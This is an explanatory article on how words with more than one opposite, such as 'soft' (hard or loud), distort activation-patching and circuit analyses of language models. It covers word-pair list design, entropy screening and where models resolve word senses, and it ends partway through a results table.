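# How words with several opposites distort circuit explanations in language models

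## Words with several opposites, and what a circuit explanation claims

The prompt "The opposite of soft is" has two good answers, "hard" for a pillow and "loud" for a voice. Nothing in the prompt shows which one the writer meant. A language model continues a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, so it has to favour one answer or divide its probability between the two.

Mechanistic interpretability uses prompts like this one to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Antonym prompts are short and usually have a one-word answer, but they are harder to study when a word has two opposites. The field's standard methods all compare one answer with another and one prompt with another. A second opposite allows more than one such comparison, and the results can get mixed together.

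In linguistics, a sense is one of the meanings a word form can have in context. A word form with several senses is polysemous, but if the senses are unrelated, the stricter term is homonym. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) illustrates the difference with "school". The building and the institution are related senses, while a school of fish is unrelated to both. "Soft" seems to have related senses, since a quiet sound and a yielding surface are both gentle. "Hard" and "loud" are its contrast partners, words that each oppose it in one sense.

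Word senses are harder to count than a dictionary suggests. Emerson quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins, "I don't believe in word senses", and cites research in which the uses of some words did not fall into separate groups. The senses of "soft" are fairly easy to separate, unlike those of many words.

### Inside the model

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table, and every layer of the model adds something to that vector. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the update at layer *l* is

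h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the vector at one token's position, a is the contribution of the attention heads and f that of a feed-forward network, or MLP. The running sum is the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons, each with a single number as its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further step turns them into probabilities.

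The embedding table holds one vector per token, so "soft" enters the model in the same form whether the topic is pillows or voices, and the model has to use the surrounding words to distinguish the senses. The model produces its answer at the position of "is", so some attention head, or chain of heads, must carry information about "soft" forward to that position.

### Swapping activations between prompts

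Activation patching is the standard way to find such a head. It needs two prompts: the clean prompt, which is the one under study, and a counterfactual prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect (many papers call this one "corrupted"). Take "The opposite of soft is" as the clean prompt and "The opposite of fast is" as the counterfactual. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

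1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and stores the internal activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the researcher feeds in the other prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the counterfactual prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its stored clean value.

If "hard" gains on "slow" in the patched run, the head probably carried something that distinguishes "soft" from "fast". The usual score is the logit difference (LD): the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a foil, a wrong answer that the researcher picks for comparison. Here the foil is "slow". Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a common scale:

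patching effect = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole clean difference. Repeating the third run for every head shows which heads matter.

Researchers can also patch counterfactual activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call patching clean activations into the counterfactual run denoising. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore an answer, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results, so a study that patches in only one direction can miss parts of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns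 the combination into "Prize". Noising the head breaks the answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because the other half of the input is still a random word. When either of two heads is enough on its own to produce the answer, noising one leaves the other working, so neither looks necessary, but denoising identifies both.

Every patch costs a run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of components and many token positions. Attribution patching, which Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces all those runs with an estimate:

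estimated effect = (clean activation − counterfactual activation) × gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation, measured on the counterfactual run. For an activation made of many numbers, the products are summed. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times.

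Attribution patching assumes that the model responds linearly between the two activations. This assumption is reasonable for something small, such as one head's output, but poor for the whole residual stream. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses to check with stricter tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, later found two kinds of failure that make it overlook components that matter, and proposed a variant, AtP*, to address them.

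### From a list of parts to a circuit

To turn a table of patching scores into an explanation, researchers have to say how the parts connect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued from image models that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms, and called these pieces of the network "circuits". In work on language models, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's components (mostly attention heads and MLP layers) and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extract a circuit automatically by using attribution patching to estimate the importance of every connection, then pruning the least important ones.

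The common check on the result is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a formula that amounts to

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component replaced. At 0 the circuit recovers nothing. At 1 it gives the same logit difference as the whole model.

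A faithfulness score of 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Some heads consistently push against the right answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear complete. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, one that rewards performance and one that penalises departures from the full model in either direction. A patching result also applies only to the prompts that produced it, so a circuit that takes "soft" to "hard" with perfect faithfulness is no evidence about how the same model gets from "soft" to "loud".

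### This answer rather than that one

The scope is narrower still, because patching traces only the differences between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that detect a political leader or lead the model to predict a country name, since they do the same thing in both runs.

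A model runs many circuits at once on any input, as Nanda notes in *How to think about activation patching*. Comparing two similar prompts is useful because it cancels out the circuits they share. But each result explains only why the model gives one answer rather than another, on one prompt rather than the other, so a summary that leaves out either comparison claims too much.

Mueller and colleagues write, "The counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". Their example is indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual prompt replaces one of these names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from simply producing the right name. They add that the score also defines the task.

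Applied to "soft", the same reasoning yields several different studies, all of which could go under the title "the antonym circuit".

| Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Score | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of soft is | The opposite of fast is | "hard" minus "slow" | Parts that carry which word to oppose |
| The opposite of soft is | The synonym of soft is | "hard" minus "gentle" | Parts that register the request for an opposite |
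| For a pillow, the opposite of soft is | For a voice, the opposite of soft is | "hard" minus "loud" | Parts that separate texture from sound |

A head might carry "soft" to the final position and raise "hard" and "loud" equally, whatever the context. In the comparison with "fast", it would score well and appear to be specific to hardness, because nobody has measured the rise in "loud". In the comparison of pillow and voice, its output would be identical in both runs, so the patch would change nothing and the head would not appear in the results. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would describe what the head does in general.

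Even on a single task, which parts researchers find depends on how they alter the prompt. Zhang and Nanda patched heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, first replacing one name with the other name in the sentence, then adding random noise to the name's vector instead. When they measured the effects by probability, they found one of the three heads known to copy the answer by swapping names, but neither of the two that detect a repeated name. With noise, they found none of the copying heads and one of the detectors. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping names.

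### Ambiguous words and mixed neurons

Polysemy, a property of words, is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, a property of parts of a model. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, though no ambiguous word is involved. Conversely, a language model could have one neuron for soft surfaces and another for soft sounds, neither of them polysemantic, and the word "soft" would still be ambiguous.

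Superposition, one proposed cause of polysemanticity, occurs when a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on a very small scale by training a network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all were active most of the time, but it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also produces a weak signal for others, but this interference stays low as long as few features are active together. Superposition can also occur in word vectors, which have no neurons to be polysemantic, so superposition and polysemanticity need separate names.

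Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in large models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image-model cases, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer Qwen model but accepts that some neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), written at Anthropic a few months earlier, takes polysemantic neurons and superposition as its starting point.

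A single neuron can make it hard to separate a word from a concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated settings, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John.

### How competing contrasts mislead

When a word has more than one opposite, three errors can follow in a circuit explanation. Most of the evidence for these errors is indirect, because it comes from experiments on ambiguous words, mixed datasets and superposition. Applying those results to words like "soft" is an inference.

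A merged circuit is a single extracted circuit that contains parts of several distinct mechanisms. Suppose a model handles texture and sound by separate routes, and a researcher averages patching scores over prompts about pillows and prompts about voices. If heads from both routes pass the threshold, the diagram will show the two mechanisms as one.

A spurious split is the reverse error, which is to treat two circuits as different mechanisms when they differ in structure but carry out the same computation. For example, a researcher might study "soft" and "hard" in one experiment and "soft" and "loud" in another, find two sets of connections that only partly overlap, and report two mechanisms. But the model may have a single procedure for finding opposites, with different heads supplying the context.

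The remaining error is giving a component the wrong role. For example, the head that carries "soft" forward for every sense is labeled a "texture head" because "slow" was the only foil. The circuit can contain exactly the right parts and reach a faithfulness of 1 even with this wrong label.

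## Choosing word pairs when the opposites overlap

Every antonym study starts from a list of word pairs, and that list can lead researchers to mislabel a head before they patch any activations. A list that pairs "quiet" with "loud" and "soft" with "hard" accepts only one opposite for each word, even though "loud" is also an opposite of "soft". A component that produces another valid opposite counts as a failure.

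### A head that answers "soft"

*Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 2024 or earlier, contains a clear example. Its author used a language model to help compile 54 pairs of common words and their opposites. Each of the 108 words is a single token in every model studied, and the author tried to keep the pairs "mostly independent".

The study searched for heads that turn a word into its opposite, and it did so from the weights alone, without running prompts. A head's query-key weights determine where it attends, and its value-output weights determine what it writes as a result. Multiplying out the value-output weights shows how much the head would raise or lower every possible next word, given the word it attends to:

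M = E · W(VO) · U

Here E holds the word vectors taken after the model's first layer, which helps represent each word, W(VO) is the head's value-output matrix, and U is the matrix that turns a vector into logits. The author kept only the rows and columns for the listed words, leaving a 108-by-108 grid. A head's score is the share of rows in which the listed opposite has the highest value. Random guessing would score under 1%.

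In Pythia-1b, a research model with about a billion parameters, the best head scores a little over 60%. The author inspected 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters and judged by eye that 11 have such heads.

For "loud", the Pythia-1b head ranks "soft" first. This counts as one of its errors because the list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard". The author remarks that even a perfect antonym head would be uncertain on such a list.

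How much could it matter? Suppose 20 of the 108 words have a second valid partner somewhere in the list, and a perfect head ranks the listed partner first for half of them. The head then gets 88 + 10 = 98 rows right, and its score is 98/108, or 91%. More generally,

ceiling = 1 − m(1 − q)/n

where n is the number of words, m the number with a second partner in the list, and q the share of those for which the listed partner comes first. The 20 is an illustration, since the post gives no count of overlapping words.

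The same formula limits how many errors the overlap can explain. A score of 60% means about 43 wrong rows. If q is one half, overlap would have to affect 86 of the 108 words to account for all of them. That isn't plausible for a list of common opposites, so most of that head's errors are probably real.

Comparisons between heads are more easily distorted. Suppose one head gets 64 listed answers and 8 valid unlisted ones, while another gets 68 listed answers and no valid unlisted ones. The second head scores higher on the list, though the first gets more opposites right (72 against 68). A researcher who follows up only the top-scoring head would then study the wrong one.

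### What the weights leave out

Value-output weights show what a head would write if it attended to the right word, but in practice it may attend to something else. A second test therefore gave the four models with the highest-scoring heads a plain list of the pairs, one per line, and measured how well each model predicted the second word of each pair. Each head's output was then replaced in turn with its average, a procedure called mean ablation. In two of the four models, ablating the head with the highest weight-based score also hurt these predictions the most.

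Overlap affects this test too, because only the listed opposite counts as correct. Any probability the model puts on "soft" after "loud" worsens the model's result, whether or not the antonym head is working.

Other heads in these models promote a whole category of words, including both opposites and near-synonyms. Given "north", one such head in Pythia-1b promotes "north", "south", "east" and "west". The author calls these category induction heads. In Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the two models that seem to lack antonym heads, the top-scoring heads appear to be category induction heads. So a head can score points on an antonym list without doing anything specific to opposites.

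Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the same kind of matrix on six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Antonymy was one of 20 relations they tested, with around 90 word pairs. They used a looser scoring rule, which counts a pair as a success if the opposite is among the head's top 10 words out of the whole vocabulary (top 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger). A head qualifies if it succeeds on at least 15% of pairs. Between 5 and 15 heads per model qualified for antonyms. The best head reached 62% in Llama-3.1 70B, 60% in Pythia 12B and 37% in Llama-3.1 8B. In those three models, the scores computed from the weights also correlated strongly (0.85 to 0.91) with the heads' outputs on real prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the word.

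Scoring by the top 10 nearly removes the ceiling, because "quiet" and "soft" can both appear there for "loud". But a category head that promotes all four compass points would also pass on "north". A separate synonym score helps distinguish category heads from antonym heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, 11 heads qualified for antonyms and 2 for synonyms, so at least nine of the antonym heads didn't qualify for synonyms. In GPT-2 XL the counts were 12 and 7, so the distinction is less certain there.

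Elhelo and Geva also removed pairs whose first word was the first word of another pair. This rule catches only overlaps already in the list. One of their two published examples pairs "right" with "wrong", and the rule cannot detect that "left" would be just as good an opposite.

More recent work gives another reason to be careful with the label "antonym head". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson used activation patching to find the heads that drive a model's performance on tasks it picks up from examples in the prompt, including antonyms. They searched separately for heads that represent the concept consistently, and found different heads in similar layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) combines patching with other methods to locate antonymy and three other relations in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and like all such work, it starts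 with a choice of word pairs.

### Drawing the list as a graph

Overlaps are easier to see in a drawing than in a column of pairs. Make each word a point, and draw a line between any two words that are opposites in some sense, including opposites the list doesn't pair. Label each line with the quality on which the words differ. Around "soft" this produces a chain:

quiet —(sound)— loud —(sound)— soft —(texture)— hard —(difficulty)— easy

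The words quiet, loud, soft, hard and easy all belong to one connected piece of the graph, which joins sound, texture and difficulty. The pair quiet–loud is therefore linked to soft–hard and hard–easy, even though it seems unrelated to both. A pair is independent only if no line connects either of its words to a word outside the pair.

Every stray line between two listed pairs makes both words it connects ambiguous. If a list contains both quiet–loud and soft–hard, the line from "loud" to "soft" gives each of those words a second partner. The 20 ambiguous words in the ceiling example could therefore come from as few as ten stray lines.

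Removing "soft" leaves quiet–loud and hard–easy, with no line between the two pairs in the graph. That is enough for a score that compares only the listed words, as in the antonym-head post, but in most patching experiments the model chooses from its whole vocabulary and can still answer "soft" when asked for the opposite of "hard". The graph for those experiments has to include opposites from outside the list.

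The graph also matters when researchers select attention heads using some pairs and test them on others. If quiet–loud is in the first set and soft–hard is in the second, the test words are less new than they seem, because "soft" was already a possible answer in the first set. Keeping all the pairs from each connected component in the same set avoids this.

### Finding the missing partners

Linguistics can help decide which lines belong in the graph. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes opposites from words that merely contrast. Opposites either differ clearly on one dimension of meaning or form a binary pair in which each word excludes the other and one is naturally understood as the negation of the other. "Night" and "day" are opposites. "Blue" and "yellow" also exclude each other, but people don't naturally understand "blue" as "not yellow".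 By the same reasoning, "north" gets a line to "south" but not to "east".

The usual source of opposites is WordNet, an English database that links words by relations such as synonymy and antonymy. It covers far fewer contrasts than speakers recognise. Mohammad and colleagues took the contrasting pairs from "most contrasting word" questions in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and found that WordNet listed fewer than 10% of them as antonyms. They don't consider this a flaw in WordNet, since contrasting pairs vastly outnumber true opposites.

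Their own method starts from what they call the contrast hypothesis: if words A and B contrast, there is a pair of opposites C and D such that A is closely related to C, and B to D. "Tropical" contrasts with "freezing" because of "hot" and "cold". The hypothesis can help find pairs missing from a list. "Soft" is closely related to "quiet", and "quiet" is the opposite of "loud", so "soft" and "loud" are worth checking. It will also produce many only loosely opposed pairs, so someone still has to check the candidates.

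Text supplies a further clue, because people like to use opposites together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, checked WordNet pairs against 17.7 million sentences of American English. They counted how often two words share a sentence and compared the counts with chance:

G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E)

The sum covers four cases (both words present, only the first, only the second, or neither), where O is the observed number of sentences and E is the number expected if the words were independent. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs appeared together in sentences at a rate significantly different from chance, compared with 76% of synonym pairs and 36% of unrelated pairs. Antonyms were also closer together, at 14 words apart on average, compared with 17 for synonyms.

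In Cao and colleagues' WordNet data, the more frequent word of an antonym pair had only about one antonym on average, so a lookup will seldom turn up a second. They also didn't separate word senses, so a count for "soft" would combine its uses for pillows and for voices. A high G² for "soft" and "loud" would support drawing a line between them, but wouldn't show how to label it.

### Five adjectives with two opposites each

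The noun an adjective modifies can be used to label the adjective's sense. Justeson and Katz (1995), in *Principled Disambiguation*, studied five common adjectives that each have two antonyms, and asked how often the noun alone reveals which sense is meant. They defined each sense by its antonym, so "old" means "not young" in "old man" and "not new" in "old house."

To collect examples in which the adjective's sense was certain, they searched a corpus of 25 million words for sentences where an adjective and one of its antonyms describe the same noun, as in "Old men saw visions and young men dreamed dreams". They found 1,535 cases. "Old" and "young" both described "man" in 64 sentences, while "old" and "new" never did. "Old" and "new" both described "house" in four sentences, while "old" and "young" never did.

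They then drew 100 random sentences for each adjective and sorted them by hand. The counts below are theirs and exclude the few sentences that fit neither antonym. The entropy column is calculated from those counts. It is 0 when one sense accounts for every use and 1 bit when the two are equally common.

| Adjective | Sentences by antonym | Entropy (bits) | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | easy 69, soft 20 | 0.77 | "hard to find"; hard rock |
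| light | heavy 67, dark 31 | 0.90 | a light load; light blue |
| old | new 48, young 44 | 1.00 | an old house; an old man |
| right | wrong 77, left 22 | 0.76 | the right answer; the right hand |
| short | long 86, tall 9 | 0.45 | a short story; a short person |

The nouns that reliably indicated one sense in the first collection determined the word's sense in 26.6% of the random sentences, with no errors. Adding general rules, such as that "light" before a colour means "not dark", raised this to 73.6%, with an error rate of 0.9%. Justeson and Katz developed these rules partly by introspection, so the higher figure depends on skilled human effort.

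"Soft" appears in the study only paired with "hard", so its second antonym is missing even from a list made specifically of words with two antonyms.

### Ambiguous words in a current list

Word lists made for interpretability research still contain words with several opposites. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for extracting human-readable concepts from a model's activations. To evaluate the method, the paper introduces 23 new sets of word pairs, most with 50 pairs each, and states that the two words in a pair differ in only one concept. Its example for the concept "weak to strong" is "soft" and "solid".

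This gives "soft" a third partner. Changing "soft" to "solid" may change strength, but it also changes firmness, and "solid" can also mean the opposite of "liquid" or "hollow". The pairs matter because Liu and colleagues train a simple classifier on them and use its output as the standard that an extracted concept should match. One mixed pair among 50 will hardly change that standard, but if many pairs mix strength with firmness, a feature that tracks firmness could be mistaken for one that tracks strength.

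### A screening procedure

A dictionary shows which opposites exist, but the model under study may favour one of them so strongly that the others hardly matter. The following check uses both kinds of information, and takes little time for a list of a hundred words:

1. List every partner of each word, from WordNet and from the other sources above, and draw the graph.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt such as "The opposite of soft is", in several wordings, and record the probability of each partner as the next word.
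3. Divide these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculate their entropy.
4. Decide whether to drop the word, tag it by sense, or accept several answers.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the partners:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the model gives "hard" a probability of 0.6 and "loud" 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is then 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two partners. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.05, the entropy would be 0.30 bits. The limit is a matter of judgement. With two partners, a limit of 0.5 bits requires the stronger one to hold at least about 89% of their joint probability.

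The sum should be recorded too. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 also give 0.92 bits, but they sum to only 0.03, so the model is mostly predicting something else and the prompt has failed to elicit an opposite.

Low entropy also doesn't prove that a word has only one opposite. If a model's probabilities for "short" matched Justeson and Katz's counts, the word would pass with an entropy of 0.45 bits, even though "tall" is also a good opposite. A prompt about people would raise the probability of "tall". The graph should therefore keep the dictionary's lines even when the model seems not to use them.

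### What each choice costs

Dropping ambiguous words is the simplest remedy, but it loses the most coverage. In the chain from "quiet" to "easy", dropping "soft" removes two of the four oppositions. Dropping Justeson and Katz's five ambiguous adjectives removes all ten oppositions, since every pair contains one of them. The study then covers only words with a single opposite, and the circuit it finds may not be the one that handles "old" or "right".

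*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes how tests of other word relations have faced the same choice. Two teams tested whether the language model BERT knows, for example, that a robin is a bird. One removed every ambiguous word and had 576 words left. The other kept ambiguous words and added an example sentence that used each in the intended sense. With these sentences, accuracy fell by about 0.05, although they should have made the task easier.

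Tagging by sense keeps all ten of the Justeson and Katz pairs. The pair "soft, hard", for example, becomes two entries for "soft", one for texture with the answer "hard" and one for sound with the answer "loud". Each entry needs a prompt that makes the sense clear, and each sense has fewer examples than the whole word. In the 1995 study, even the full set of rules left about a quarter of the sentences unsorted, so anyone who takes prompts from natural text will also have to discard some.

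If several answers are accepted, no words have to be dropped. The score for "soft" becomes the combined probability of "hard" and "loud", 0.9 in the example, and a head passes if either word ranks first. However, the score can't distinguish a head that picks the opposite to suit the context from one that produces "hard" every time. The list of accepted answers also has to be strict. If it includes "east" as an answer to "north", category heads will again pass as antonym heads.

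## Fixing the intended sense and finding where the model resolves it

An entry such as "soft, for texture" needs a prompt in which "soft" clearly has that sense. Researchers usually add a cue, a word that fits only one of the senses, such as "fabric" in "soft fabric" or "voice" in "soft voice". The order of the words matters in a patching experiment because a model that reads left to right can use the cue only at the cue's position and later ones. In "soft fabric", the cue comes after "soft", so the activations at "soft" can't reflect it.

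### When the cue comes after the word

Attention reaches only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "soft" in "soft fabric" contains nothing about fabric at any layer. If the text before "soft" is the same, "soft fabric" and "soft voice" produce identical vectors at "soft", and copying one into the other run changes nothing. The runs first differ at the next word. A researcher who patches only "soft" would measure no effect at any layer and might conclude that the model doesn't use the intended sense, even if it answers "hard" for the fabric and "loud" for the voice.

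This mistake is easy to make with English adjectives because they usually come before their nouns. In "old house" and "old man", the noun determines the sense of "old", but it comes after "old" and so can't affect the vector there.

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) describes the same limit in embeddings, the vectors that search tools use to compare texts. It proposes entering the text twice, so that the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second. An antonym prompt can do the same on a small scale by repeating "soft" after the cue.

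| Prompt | What the vector at "soft" can contain |
|---|---|
| The opposite of a soft fabric is a | Nothing about the fabric |
| For a fabric, the opposite of soft is | The cue |
| Think of a soft fabric. The opposite of soft is | Nothing at the first "soft", the cue at the second |

A late cue also leaves the earlier vector unchanged. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) studies garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into one grammatical analysis and then force another. Only the states computed after the correcting word can encode the new analysis, and the old one leaves traces in later predictions. By analogy, the vector at "soft" may be closer to the texture sense before "voice" appears, and later attention heads can still copy from it.

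*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) gives some evidence that models favour one sense of an ambiguous word when the context doesn't indicate which is intended. It tested four models on artificial homonyms, each of which combined two ordinary words. With no cue, the vector for a homonym was closer to the more frequent of its two components. A cue moved it towards the intended one in the middle layers. But the vectors for artificial words with a single broad meaning didn't change at all when a narrower term appeared nearby. "Soft" could resemble either kind. If a model treats it as one broad word meaning roughly "gentle", it may not resolve the sense at "soft" but only when it has to produce an opposite.

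### Nouns with the cue in front

The most careful work on this uses nouns, because the word that signals a noun's sense can come before it without sounding odd. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) contains 112 ambiguous English words, each in four short sentences, two per sense. For "bat", the sentences are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". For most of the words, the four sentences differ by only one word.

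The four sentences make six pairs per word. Seventy-seven people rated how related the two uses in each pair were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median rating was 4 for uses with the same sense, 2 for different senses that dictionaries list under one entry, and 0 for homonyms. People therefore regard the senses of a polysemous word as partly related, so a model that represents them as fairly close isn't necessarily wrong.

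Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) used these ratings to test Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They kept only the 84 nouns, which make 504 sentence pairs, because the cues for the verbs come after them. For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the model's vectors for the ambiguous noun in the two sentences (0 if they point the same way, larger as they diverge). They then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings these distances explained.

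The best layer explained 0.15 of the variance in the 14M model, 0.524 in the 410M model and 0.598 in the 6.9B model, the highest of any model tested. Agreement among people was 0.64 on the same scale. Most of the improvement comes by 410M parameters, since that model achieved 92% of the 12B model's result with about 3% of its parameters.

Rivière and Trott next looked for attention heads that connect the noun to its cue, for example "lamb" to "marinated". In the 14M model, one head in layer 3 placed 76% of its attention on the cue on average. Its attention to the cue and the model's performance both rose at about the same point in training. Many things improve at that stage, however, so the match in timing is weak evidence. The head might also do something simpler, since the cue always stood directly before the noun. They ran three stress tests to find out:

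1. They compared each head's attention to the cue with its usual attention to whatever word comes just before. The layer-3 head attended to cues more strongly than that habit would predict, and in the 410M model 11 heads did.
2. They inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The layer-3 head now attended mainly to the last word of the filler. A neighbouring head in the same layer still found the cue, as did several heads in the 410M model.
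3. They changed the cue's part of speech, as in "He polished the case". In the 14M model, almost entirely separate heads attended to verb cues and noun cues. The 410M model had a few heads that attended to both.

In the second test, the strongest head in the small model could easily have been assigned the wrong role. On the original sentences, it looked like a head that resolves senses. With two extra words in the prompt, it looked much more like a head that attends to the previous word.

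The 410M heads passed more of these tests, but removing them had less effect. Rivière and Trott zeroed the weights that direct each head's attention, then did the same to control heads in the same layers for comparison. In the 14M model, removing the layer-3 heads reduced explained variance by about 0.03 more than removing the controls, a large loss for a model whose explained variance reaches only 0.15. In the 410M model, the extra loss was about 0.001 averaged over layers, and there was none in the best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, since it has 16 times as many. If so, a circuit study that noises one head at a time could miss the whole group of overlapping heads.

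They haven't tested whether these heads respond specifically to ambiguity. A head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may link it to "pork" just as strongly, which would mean it connects modifiers to nouns in general. The head's layer also varied across nine 14M models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The head with the strongest attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others, so layer numbers from one model are a poor guide to where another resolves "soft".

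### Senses that move apart and then closer

Attention to a cue shows where information could enter, but not what happens to it afterwards. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. It uses homonyms such as "bank" and words whose meaning has spread to a new field, such as "mouse". The two groups gave nearly the same results, so the findings may also apply to a polysemous word like "soft".

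For each pair of sentences they measured the cosine distance between the vectors at the ambiguous word. They also converted each layer's vector directly into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. To compare the two sets of probabilities they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In all three models, the vectors were farthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged again in the late ones, but the predictions kept diverging and differed most near the end. In GPT-2 Small, the average KL divergence for homonyms rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

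A researcher who compares only late vectors could therefore underestimate how well a model separates two senses. The two measures can move in opposite directions because predictions tend to become more confident with depth, and two confident predictions of different words have a large divergence even if the vectors behind them are similar. In the last layers of the two larger models, some predictions were so certain that the divergence became infinite.

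The distances also reflect differences other than sense. In the pair "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the cues "river" and "deposit" come after "bank", so they can't affect its vector. The two vectors differ only because of the opening words and the position of "bank" in the sentence. The sentences "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", a pair the study kept for all three models, are identical up to "pen", so the distance at that word must be exactly 0 in every layer.

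Scott and colleagues ran a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these and 0.55 for homonyms, so word order alone doesn't explain the separation. But most reordered sentences keep the same vocabulary and parts of speech, while many homonym pairs change both.

### What the patch replaced

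To test whether the late vectors matter, Scott and colleagues then patched the whole residual-stream vector from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time. They call their main score swap effectiveness:

swap effectiveness = D(P swapped ‖ P original) / D(P swapped ‖ P source)

The numerator measures how far the patch has moved the prediction from the original, and the denominator measures how far the new prediction still is from that of the source sentence, which supplied the vector. If the patch does nothing, the score is 0. A score of 1 means the new prediction is equally far from both. The score has no upper limit, because the denominator shrinks to 0 as the new prediction approaches the source sentence's. With a numerator of 10, the remaining distance is 0.5 at a score of 20 and 0.01 at a score of 1,000, so both scores mean the prediction has changed almost completely to the source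 sentence's.

They also counted how many of the ten likeliest next words matched the source sentence. The results for homonyms are below, with ranges covering both directions of patching.

| Model | Layers | Cosine distance | Share of top 10 matching source | Swap effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | early | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.11–0.14 |
| | middle | 0.22 | 0.77–0.79 | 22–25 |
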